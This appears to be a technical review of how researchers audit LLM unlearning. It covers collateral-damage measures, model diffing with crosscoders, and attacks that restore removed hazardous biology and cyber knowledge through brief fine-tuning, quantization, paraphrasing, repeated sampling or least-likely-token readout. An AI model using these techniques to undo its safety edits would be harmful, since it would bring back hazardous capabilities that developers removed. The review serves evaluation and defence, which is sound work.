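| Method | Shift on adjacent security text | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.8% | 70 |
| NPO | 11.8% | 58 |
| SimNPO | 10.8% | 48 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 7.8% | 32 |
| RMU | 6.1% | 58 |

DPO had the largest shift but lost the fewest answers, while Adaptive-RMU had one of the smallest shifts but lost the most. An auditor who ranked the damage to these models by shift would have got the order badly wrong.

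Across all 12 methods, the internal gap was essentially uncorrelated with the gap in accuracy (r = −0.13). With only 12 methods, the 95% interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.48, which is too wide to rule out a relationship. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that their measure provides something that accuracy tests don't. But a measure unrelated to damage would also be uncorrelated with accuracy, so the low correlation alone doesn't show that theirs is useful.

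The TRIAGE paper says that its results do not establish that the gap predicts damage to the model's behaviour. A shift may mean that the model lost knowledge, suppressed it or began to process it differently. Nobody knows where a model's weights store a given piece of knowledge, so there is nothing to check the measure against. The result also depends on the texts used, and TRIAGE could miss an edit that affects only some ways of phrasing a request. The paper recommends using TRIAGE to choose which models need more testing.

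### Choosing a fair set of neighbours

The adjacency gap and any accuracy test on adjacent questions depend on what the auditor counts as adjacent. Ataee and Triantafillou require that adjacent material not need any of the information the developer wanted to remove, because losing it would then be intended. They also require that the original model do clearly better than chance on it, because otherwise there is nothing to lose. Zephyr got only 52.5% of the adjacent biology questions right before unlearning, which leaves less room to detect a loss than Llama's 77.5%.

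Auditors can also check whether the model handles the forget text and the adjacent text with the same weights. Ataee and Triantafillou list the weights most sensitive to each collection of text, then count how many the forget text shares with the adjacent text and with generic text. For weapons knowledge, the forget text shared more of these weights with the adjacent text than with generic text on both models they checked.

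For MUSE's Harry Potter task, however, the adjacent text shared fewer important weights with the forget text in Zephyr than Wikipedia did, even though it came from the same fictional universe and was closer in meaning to the forget text than in any of the other benchmarks. This makes it less impressive when unlearning leaves the adjacent text nearly unchanged on that task. NPO shifted Llama-3.1-8B by 13.29% on the forget text and only 0.03% on the adjacent text, perhaps partly because the two had little overlap inside the model to begin with.

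A small shift on the target is also ambiguous. Most methods barely changed the models on TOFU, whose invented authors the models had only just learned about. Removing such recent knowledge may need only a small change, or the methods may have failed.

### What retraining brought back

Ataee and Triantafillou also tested 11 of the Llama-3.1-8B models with a relearning attack. They trained each model briefly on material like the forget set, going through 50 documents five times, to see whether the knowledge would return. The RMU model's score on hazardous biology rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost exactly the original model's 69.8%, and the Adaptive-RMU model's rose from 26.9% to 68.7%. The gradient ascent model stayed at 24.7%, but only because unlearning had damaged its abilities generally, which left it scoring about 27% on the rest of MMLU.

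The attack also repaired much of the collateral damage, even though the attackers had trained only on forget documents. The Adaptive-RMU model's accuracy on adjacent computer security questions rose from 30% to 75%, the original level, and the RMU model's rose from 50% to 75%. These methods had apparently suppressed harmless knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge, and the attack restored both. The test had only about 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a rise from 6 right answers to 15 is hard to explain by chance.

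Models with a larger internal shift on the forget text tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.03), but this correlation is less useful than it seems. Five methods had lowered the hazardous scores without wrecking the model, and in each case at least 95% of the drop was reversed, so the size of the recovery depended almost entirely on the size of the original drop. Methods that changed nothing had small shifts and nothing to recover, which would produce much of the correlation.

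BLUR includes training texts for the same kind of attack, some more closely related to the target than others. After gradient ascent on weapons knowledge, the overlap with the original model's answers was 0.12. It rose to 0.31 after training on closely related text that didn't contain the answers, to 0.17 after training on general college biology, and to 0.15 after training on meaningless placeholder text.

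### Comparing two models' features

To use the methods above, auditors must know the target or at least start with a set of questions. In model diffing, they compare the internals of two models to try to work out what changed without that information. This is difficult because a single number in a model's activations usually responds to several unrelated things, so a change in it might relate to chemistry, legal language or both.

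Researchers therefore train a separate program to describe the activations as combinations of features. Each feature is a pattern that ideally corresponds to one concept, such as statistical significance or religious writing. There may be 100,000 features, but only a few are active for any one token, so researchers call them sparse.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, used a version called a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for two models at once. They gave the original and the edited model the same 200 million tokens of general text and recorded the activations a, at one layer, for each token. The crosscoder turns each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths z, then uses z to reconstruct both:

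a_original ≈ z · D_original

a_edited ≈ z · D_edited

Each row of the tables D_original and D_edited shows how one feature contributes to the activations of the original or edited model. If a feature's row is large for the original model and small for the edited one, the edit probably suppressed that concept. The opposite pattern suggests the edit strengthened it. Another language model then reads the texts on which the feature was most active and describes what they have in common. The tool, MNEME, groups these descriptions under headings such as "religion". MNEME needs neither the fine-tuning data nor a list of likely side effects.

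The team tested MNEME in three situations. In the first, they used RMU to remove weapons knowledge from three models and checked whether MNEME's headings matched the MMLU subjects whose scores had changed. The paper's summary reports accuracy of up to 95%, while the detailed results range from 92% to 98%. Random guessing scored 47%.

Another test of MNEME used a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. MNEME predicted with 92.2% accuracy which MMLU-Pro subjects the model had got worse at, but it found only 63% of them. It also identified 68.2% of the features linked to the model's harmful answers, although the paper's introduction gives 50%.

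The last test of MNEME used Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained either on the ten examples that make it "absolutely obedient" or on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions. MNEME identified 82.2% of the relevant harmful features after the obedience training and 92.9% after Alpaca. GPT-4o did slightly better in the Alpaca case (94.1%) by guessing from general knowledge what such training might do.

These results don't yet show that MNEME can find damage that no test covers. In the unlearning experiment, Kassem and colleagues graded the tool against MMLU, so anyone who had looked at the MMLU subject scores would already have known the answers. The tool's agreement with a benchmark it didn't use is still useful evidence. To show that it can find untested damage, someone would have to take its predictions about subjects outside MMLU, write new questions on those subjects and test both models.

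The results are even weaker evidence about false alarms. For harmful features, MNEME's reported precision is 100%, meaning that everything it flagged was correct, but its accuracy is also identical to the share of true cases it found. Both can hold only if the test contained nothing but true cases, which would make false alarms impossible. In the MMLU-Pro comparison, random guessing also has a precision of 100%, which would mean that every subject was damaged, but MNEME's own figures imply that fewer than one in five were. If those figures are right, a tool that always predicted no damage would have been correct more than 80% of the time.

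Crosscoders are known to raise false alarms. Training for the early versions penalized every active feature, and in 2025 Minder and colleagues found that this could make a concept seem to belong to only one model when both had it. The penalty could shrink a shared feature's row to almost nothing in one of the tables, or split the concept into two features, one for each model. An auditor would then report a change that never happened. Minder and colleagues proposed checking how much each feature contributes in both models, and using a different kind of training that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. MNEME uses that training, which reduces the problem. An auditor could check for false alarms directly by comparing the original with a copy whose behaviour has not changed, for example after a few steps of training on ordinary text, and counting how many features the tool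 flags.

Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that a changed feature is only correlated with a side effect and doesn't prove that the edit caused it. A language model writes the descriptions, so they can also be wrong. MNEME also depends on the text it runs through the two models. General text covers many subjects, but a rare skill may hardly appear in 200 million tokens, which would give the crosscoder little chance to learn a feature for it.

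## How much unlearned knowledge comes back after a little retraining?

A model that answers correctly after a relearning attack may have kept the knowledge all along or learned it again from the attacker's training text. The attack on the TRIAGE models restored nearly all their lost accuracy on hazardous biology, but the attackers trained them on documents similar to the forget set, and those documents may have contained some of the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem.

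### Removed or only hidden

They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization (WHO) began in 1948. Imagine another world in which it began in 1949, and suppose that developers in both worlds train a model and then unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody could tell from the finished weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

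Here Y is the answer, θ is the model's weights after training, and U(θ) is its weights after unlearning. The mutual information I measures how much the weights reduce uncertainty about the answer. If both years are equally likely, it ranges from 0 bits, when the weights contain no information about the answer, to 1 bit, when they determine it. The definition applies only to facts that a model can't work out from its other knowledge. A model with rough knowledge of history could still rule out 1348, even if it had completely unlearned the date.

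Nobody can calculate how much unlearned knowledge a real model still holds, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, made a model unlearn all of them, then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. The retraining text didn't contain the test answers, so the model must have kept any it got right. Zheng and colleagues used the same reasoning when they retrained a model on half of their fictional people and tested it on the other half.

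The main experiments used the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and three sets of facts it had learned in its original training: the years of major 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. For MMLU, the retraining questions and the test questions came from different groups of subjects. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. They measured the result as

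recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

with both accuracies taken on the test facts. They considered only unlearned models whose accuracy on the retain set had fallen by no more than 5%. For all three methods and all three sets of facts, the recovery rate was at least 88%.

Correct guesses raise the recovery rate. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned one guessed at random, the recovery rate would be 36% even though no knowledge had come back. With the same original score and a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model would score about 62%. Its lead over the 25% expected from guessing would be 81% of the original's, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

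Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, retraining brought back most of the unlearned years. So the need to spare other knowledge doesn't fully explain why the methods failed.

The team also tried the test on a model that certainly still had the knowledge. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half, leaving the first half unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised it to 83%.

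Facts that a model learned by fine-tuning looked easier to remove. In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the whole model on random birthdays before unlearning them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, and guessing would give at least 25%. Researchers also use fine-tuning to add the facts in benchmarks such as TOFU, so a method that works there may fail on knowledge from the original training. But the comparison used only one set of birthdays.

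A high recovery rate is good evidence that the knowledge survived. A low rate is weaker evidence that it is gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not uncover the rest. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

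Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared retraining with other attacks. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model for each method, and added one model published by another team, for a total of 65. They ran 11 attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt. The other six were tampering attacks, of which two disturbed the model's activations, one pruned its weights, and three fine-tuned it on either biology papers or Wikipedia articles.

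These are the results for the best version from each of six methods:

| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
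| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting pushes the activations for forget-set text away from their original direction. It did very well on the usual measures, with the target score near chance, general ability barely reduced, and the best prompt attack gaining only 2 points. But a tampering attack brought the score back to 66%, close to the original 70%.

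None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points. Some of the training papers came from the forget set, so the models could have learned a few answers from them, but they are unlikely to have learned enough biology in one step to explain a gain that large.

TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, resisted retraining best, but the model could hardly write fluently afterwards, so its resistance is of little practical use. The loss of fluency can't fully explain the resistance, because the gradient difference model wrote just as badly and still recovered to 67%.

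### What tampering says about prompts nobody has tried

People who can use a model only through a chat window can't change its weights, so the company offering it mainly needs to know what a clever prompt could extract. Because nobody can try every prompt, the best prompt attack found so far shows only the minimum that prompts can extract. Someone may find a better attack after the model's release.

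Tampering can provide a more cautious estimate. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. So if fine-tuning recovers little from a model, a new prompt probably won't recover much more. This isn't guaranteed, because the pattern comes from one set of experiments on models made from the same original, and the new prompt did better than fine-tuning on five of them.

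The estimate can also be much too cautious. For the representation rerouting model, it would be 66%, while the best known prompt attack reached only 28%. The 66% figure is realistic for a model if its weights are public or customers can fine-tune it, but it may greatly exaggerate the risk if users can only chat with it.

Milder tampering recovered less, but it was better at showing which models were vulnerable. Pruning, disturbing the activations and training on Wikipedia all tended to work best on the models that were most open to prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also used a model's results under four attacks to predict its worst result under prompt attacks that were not among the four. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when they included tampering attacks in the four.

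### How little the training text needs to contain

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues used five methods to unlearn hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then retrained the resulting models on text only loosely related to that knowledge. GPT wrote the text as general background based on public articles, and the team made sure that none of it directly answered a test question. GPT-4 graded the models' written answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.9, the unlearned models between 1.1 and 2.2, and the retrained models between 5.0 and 6.2.

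These grades are another language model's ratings of answer quality, which are weaker evidence than accuracy on questions with known answers. The team's experiment on a Harry Potter novel is more convincing. They trained a Llama model to recite an excerpt, unlearned the excerpt, and then retrained the model on general facts about three of the characters, using no text from the excerpt. They gave the model the first halves of 15 passages and measured how much of each continuation matched the book. The overlap was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 0.78 after retraining. For the other four unlearning methods, the overlap after retraining was between 0.44 and 0.72. A model can't produce a novelist's exact words by chance, so the text must have survived in the weights. The model had learned the excerpt through fine-tuning, so knowledge added that way isn't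 always easy to remove.

Hu and colleagues used lists of first names to show how this could happen. They trained a model to memorize lists in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Then they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If each original list had contained the pair seven times, the model added "Mark" in every test after 17 steps. It did so in 23% of tests if the pair had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Most unlearning methods make each word of the forget set less likely but leave the links between words intact, so when retraining makes one word likely again, the model can produce the next one too.

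How much knowledge comes back may depend on the test used. When researchers attacked a model unlearned with RMU, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions recovered easily, but its ability to complete sentences about the target did not.

### Same subject or same sentence?

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining on text closely related to the unlearned subject lost most of its advantage over other text when the comparison was corrected. Results from the BLUR benchmark had appeared to show that related text restored the most knowledge. But BLUR's researchers trained for one pass through each set of texts, and the sets differed in size, so some provided more training steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when they stopped. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and used the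 best result reached during training. On the Harry Potter task, even meaningless placeholder text then restored about as much knowledge as closely related text.

They then used TOFU to compare retraining on the same subject with retraining on the same sentence form. The target questions asked for the full names of invented authors, such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions in the same form about the full names of different authors. The questions in the same form restored more of the lost names after all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, for example, they restored names within a few retraining steps, while the questions about the same authors restored none.

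The knowledge seems to come back because unlearning mostly suppresses the wrong words. The answers repeat similar stock phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", so training against them suppresses these phrases more than the names. Retraining on similar sentences restores the phrases, and the names come back with them. This could also help explain why, in Deeb and Roger's test, retraining on questions from one group of MMLU subjects restored answers on another, since all the questions had the same multiple-choice form.

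The evidence is weaker outside TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity by counting the character changes needed to turn one sentence into another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the BLUR texts scored between 0.18 and 0.23 against their targets, and such small differences can't explain much. If the finding holds more widely, a company that offers fine-tuning could not prevent relearning just by rejecting training data on forbidden subjects.

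Yoon and colleagues also tested a simple remedy by having GPT-4o rephrase the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, retraining in the original form no longer brought any names back. The model also kept more of what it was meant to keep, with an average score of 0.31 on the retain set instead of 0.16.

### Recovery without retraining

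Unlearned knowledge can also return when someone quantizes the model, a finding that *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) attributes to a separate Zhang team (2025). A likely reason is that unlearning changes most weights only slightly, to avoid damaging other knowledge. Suppose a 4-bit format can store 16 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.43, rounding turns both into 0.467 and the change disappears. When this happens to enough weights, the quantized model is close to a quantized copy of the original.

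Quantizing an unlearned model doesn't always bring the knowledge back. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) recovered hardly any private details this way in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Singh and colleagues recovered nothing at 8 or 4 bits from a model unlearned with their own method, JensUn. But they didn't quantize models unlearned with other methods, so it isn't clear that the attack would have worked on any model in their experiment.

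Rephrasing a question may be enough to recover unlearned knowledge without retraining. Singh and colleagues wrote 15 paraphrases of each forget-set question and asked each one twice, once on its own and once after three other questions with their answers. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. Compared with asking each question once, this raised measured accuracy on the forget set by up to 43 points after unlearning. It also raised the original model's accuracy by 31 points, to 76%, so a single question underestimates what a model knows even before unlearning. The answers were specific dates, names and places, so lucky guesses probably explain little of the increase, though a model is more likely to guess correctly in 30 attempts than in one.

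Asking the same question repeatedly can have a similar effect. Most tests take only the model's most likely answer, but chatbots usually answer with some randomness. If an unlearned model still gives the old answer 2% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. They would still have to recognize it among the wrong answers. If a question has only a few possible answers, a model that never knew the fact would also sometimes give the right one.

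Repeated sampling fails when unlearning has made the right answer extremely unlikely, but that low probability can itself reveal the answer. The team that studied private details invented 400 people and fine-tuned a model to remember each person's postcode, blood type, year of birth and social insurance number. They then made the model unlearn some of these details. After unlearning with a version of gradient ascent, it answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But when the team looked only at letters and digits and chose the *least* likely one at each position, they recovered up to 97% of the unlearned postcodes, because gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking.

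This attack requires the model's probabilities for every token, which chatbot users don't normally have. But it shows the risk of relying on one kind of test. Deeb and Roger's retraining recovered few of the facts that a model had learned by fine-tuning and then unlearned with gradient difference, a closely related method. A different kind of test might have found many of them.

### Methods that hold up better

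Some methods are meant to survive retraining, but several have done badly when other researchers tested them. One of these, RepNoise, replaces the activations for harmful text with noise. Deeb and Roger had to try many learning rates and training lengths, but they recovered as much from a RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original. In Che and colleagues' experiments, tampering raised a RepNoise model's score from 29% to 65%.

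Another approach, proposed by Fan and colleagues in 2025, adds sharpness-aware minimization to unlearning. This technique looks for weights whose performance changes little when the weights change slightly, so that a little retraining should not undo the unlearning. When Singh and colleagues combined it with NPO, accuracy on the forget set rose from 15% after unlearning to 58% after retraining, and the model's general answers had become much worse. They report that they tried several settings and could not get it to work on their data, so it may do better elsewhere. A later comparison, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found that it sometimes helped slightly but often harmed general ability.

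Private details are hard to protect too. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal information, including details from emails at the energy company Enron. They found that most methods changed mainly the model's last layers and left the earlier ones nearly intact. They tried two improvements, choosing the forget examples more carefully and changing several layers at once, but fine-tuning still recovered 32% and 30% of the details, respectively.

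JensUn does much better. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions and to keep its original probabilities on the retain set. For both purposes it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with their average M:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Unlike KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot grow without limit. It also pushes the model's outputs less at the start of unlearning, when the model gives the words "No idea" a very small probability q. The size of the push is 2(1 − q) with KL divergence and q(1 − q) · log((1 + q) / q) with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If q is 0.01, these come to 1.98 and 0.05. The smaller initial push does less damage to other knowledge, so developers can continue unlearning for longer.

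Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on a small Llama model, with 100 questions about five historical events such as the Cod Wars. Accuracy on these questions fell from 76% to zero, while accuracy on related questions fell only from 60% to 56%. The team then retrained the models for 600 steps, either on unrelated facts or on the retain set. The table gives accuracy on the forget set, counting a question as known if the model answered any version of it correctly:

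| Method | Unlearning steps | Before retraining | Retrained on unrelated facts | Retrained on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The result depends on the number of unlearning steps. After the default 200 steps, retraining on the retain set raised JensUn to 23%, about the same as RMU. Only the model unlearned for 400 steps stayed at 3%. A developer who saw only the scores from before retraining would have had no reason to continue past 200 steps.

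In a harder attack, the team retrained a JensUn model on the forget-set questions about two of the five events and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Some knowledge had survived, but far less than with gradient difference. The team used a single learning rate for the main attacks, and Deeb and Roger needed a wide search to defeat RepNoise, so a more persistent attacker might recover more from JensUn.

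Xiao and colleagues try to explain why most unlearning is so easy to reverse. The activations for forget-set text vary mainly along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along these directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change that T steps of retraining undo along direction k is approximately

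recovered share = 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has undone 90% of the change along the first, it has undone only about 2% along the other.

Minor-component unlearning (MCU) therefore ignores the dominant directions when it calculates what to change. Xiao and colleagues combined it with several existing methods and attacked the results with Deeb and Roger's test. One of these methods, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. Another technique, CIR, removes the dominant directions from each update to the weights. These are some of the results for an 8-billion-weight Llama, which originally scored 57.6% on the cyber questions and 64.0% on the biology questions:

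| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

With the full combination, accuracy stayed close to chance even after 100 passes through the retraining questions, and MMLU fell by less than a point. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU made little difference without it. The extra gain from MCU is uncertain because the test sets contained only about 41 cyber and 29 biology questions. The team also chose one of MCU's settings partly by how well the model resisted the attack, which would make the results look somewhat better than they would on new questions. But these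 problems can't easily explain the 23-point difference from RMU in each subject.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at their own method, MCU, by training the unlearned model's activations to match the original model's. A model unlearned by gradient ascent recovered almost completely, while the one unlearned with MCU was the most resistant. Real attackers would have little reason to use this attack, since they would need the original model and could simply use that. Quantization and prompt attacks are more realistic threats, but the researchers have not yet tested MCU against either.

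## Can knowledge be detected inside a model that no longer states it?

Retraining finds leftover knowledge by changing the weights, but researchers can also look for it in the activations of the unchanged model. For each token, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, written h below. Each layer computes a result from the list and adds it to h, and the output layer turns the final version into probabilities for the next token. An auditor who has the weights can read or replace h after any layer.

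### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists. Suppose you want to know whether a model can still tell right answers about viruses from wrong ones. You run it on several hundred questions with answers attached, record h at one layer, and label each answer right or wrong. A linear probe then computes

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w gives a weight to each number in h, and b is a constant. Training the probe adjusts w and b but leaves the model unchanged, and you then test the probe on questions left out of its training. Because a linear probe can only multiply and add, its success suggests that the information was already in the activations in a simple form, whereas a larger probe might compute the answer itself.

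According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers have used probes to recover the grammar of a sentence, facts about the world and the right answers to questions that a model got wrong. But a successful probe shows only that the model contains the information, not that it uses it.

### Answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues measured how much more ordinary models encode than they say. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and added the right answer if it had not come up. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

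K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on how you score an answer. The team used three external scores, which need only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The three external scores ranked three, two and five of the pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

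Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, a relative difference like that between 0.5 and 0.7. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The probe can't simply have memorized the test facts, because its training questions did not reveal them.

Some of the gap may come from the comparison. The team counts knowledge as hidden only if the internal score exceeds every possible external one, but they tried only three external scores. Asking the model to judge an answer worked better than the other two in every case, so a better question might narrow the gap further. The probe was also trained on labelled answers, which gave it an advantage.

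For 7.2% of the questions, the model never gave a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Luck probably explains some of these cases. With four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put a single right answer first a fifth of the time. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

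None of these models had undergone unlearning. If a probe detects more knowledge in an unlearned model than its answers show, an auditor should therefore check how large that gap was before the unlearning.

### Images that a classifier no longer names

The clearest account of how an edit can leave knowledge in place comes from image classifiers. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made classifiers forget whole categories, such as aeroplanes. They then froze each model and trained a linear probe on its last layer of features, using images from all the categories, including the forgotten ones. These are some of the accuracies on the forgotten categories:

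| Model | Own answers, 1 of 10 categories | Probe, 1 of 10 | Probe, 1 of 100 | Probe, 20 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| Retain model | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |

After unlearning with random labels, the model never named the forgotten category, but a probe could still identify that category almost as well as it could in the original model.

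The last row makes this less impressive, because a probe on the retain model recognized 77.4% of aeroplanes even though the model had never seen one in training. A new classifier can learn the category quickly from features, such as wings and edges, that the model learned from other categories. In the experiment with 100 categories, the probe did better on the retain model than on either unlearned model, so that experiment gives no evidence that the unlearned models kept anything specific to the forgotten category.

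The experiment with 20 forgotten categories gives much stronger evidence. Five methods reduced the model's own accuracy on those categories below 10%, but probes on the five resulting models scored between 55% and 61%, about twice as high as on the retain model.

Gao and colleagues explain the surviving features by a misaligned final layer. That layer gives each category k a score

score = wₖ · h

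where wₖ is the category's own list of weights. In a well-trained classifier, the features of all aeroplane images cluster around an average, μₖ, and wₖ points in the same direction, so aeroplanes get a high aeroplane score. The team proved that, if the clusters are perfectly regular and stay where they are, unlearning with gradient ascent turns the weights around:

wₖ = −(1 − γ) · μₖ, with γ between 0 and 1

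An aeroplane then gets a strongly negative aeroplane score, although its features haven't changed.

To test this, they repeated the unlearning but allowed only the final layer to change. With random labels on the ten-category task, the model still named none of the forgotten images correctly and kept 93.4% accuracy on the others. Its features were identical to those of the original model, so we can't tell from a score of zero whether the features survived.

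A fact can't be hidden in a language model in quite this way, because the model's output layer covers its whole vocabulary. Reversing the weights for "Paris" would remove the word from every sentence, not just from answers about the capital of France. The team leaves language models to future work.

They also tried to force unlearning to change the features by fixing each category's weights to its average features. With one method, probe accuracy on single forgotten categories such as aeroplanes fell to 31%, far below the retain model's 77%, which means the model had also lost general features. With random labels, the model still named 81% of the forgotten images.

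### What the probe learned for itself

A control task checks how much a probe can learn without help from the model. You might randomly label each author in a dataset "red" or "blue", then train the same kind of probe to predict the colours. The model contains no information about these random labels, so if the probe predicts them better than chance in new sentences about the same authors, it has memorized them. If the probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, the real result is only weak evidence that the model contains the knowledge being tested.

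A control task would not have caught the problem with the aeroplanes, because the probe relied on real but general features. Catching it requires running the same probe on a retain model.

Another precaution is to keep the removed material out of the probe's training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with sequences generated by an artificial grammar. The experimenters fine-tune a model on a version of the grammar with some rules deleted, fit a probe using only the kept rules, then test it on the deleted ones. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the kept ones. A low score is harder to interpret, since the model may still represent the deleted rules in a different form.

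### Reading intermediate layers through the output layer

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, avoids training altogether. Normally the output layer, a table of weights W, turns the final list into probabilities:

p = softmax(W · h_final)

The logit lens applies a model's final output step, including softmax, to an earlier layer, which gives a probability for each possible next word. If you ask an unlearned model where the Eiffel Tower is, and "Paris" is the top word after layer 20 of 32 but has disappeared by the last layer, the later layers have probably suppressed an answer that the earlier ones produced. The answer can't have come from a trained probe, because the logit lens doesn't use one.

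The lens works only where h is in a form the output layer can decode. In early layers it often isn't, and unlearning can change the form without removing the knowledge. The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer. This helps, but it is again unclear what the translation itself has learned. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also points out that readings of this kind are largely descriptive.

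Tests that read a model's inner layers can also fail completely. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) connected layer 11 of a 16-layer Llama to an output layer trained without the forget set. The resulting models did so badly on every measure that the team left this test out of its main comparison.

### Comparing whole sets of activations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't look for a particular answer. It compares how two models arrange the same texts. Let X and Y hold their activations, with a row for each text and every column shifted to average zero. The simplest version is

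CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if the two are unrelated. It is good at showing that an edit has disturbed a model broadly. But two models could differ on someone's phone number and still have a CKA of almost 1, and an edit could rearrange the activations without removing any fact.

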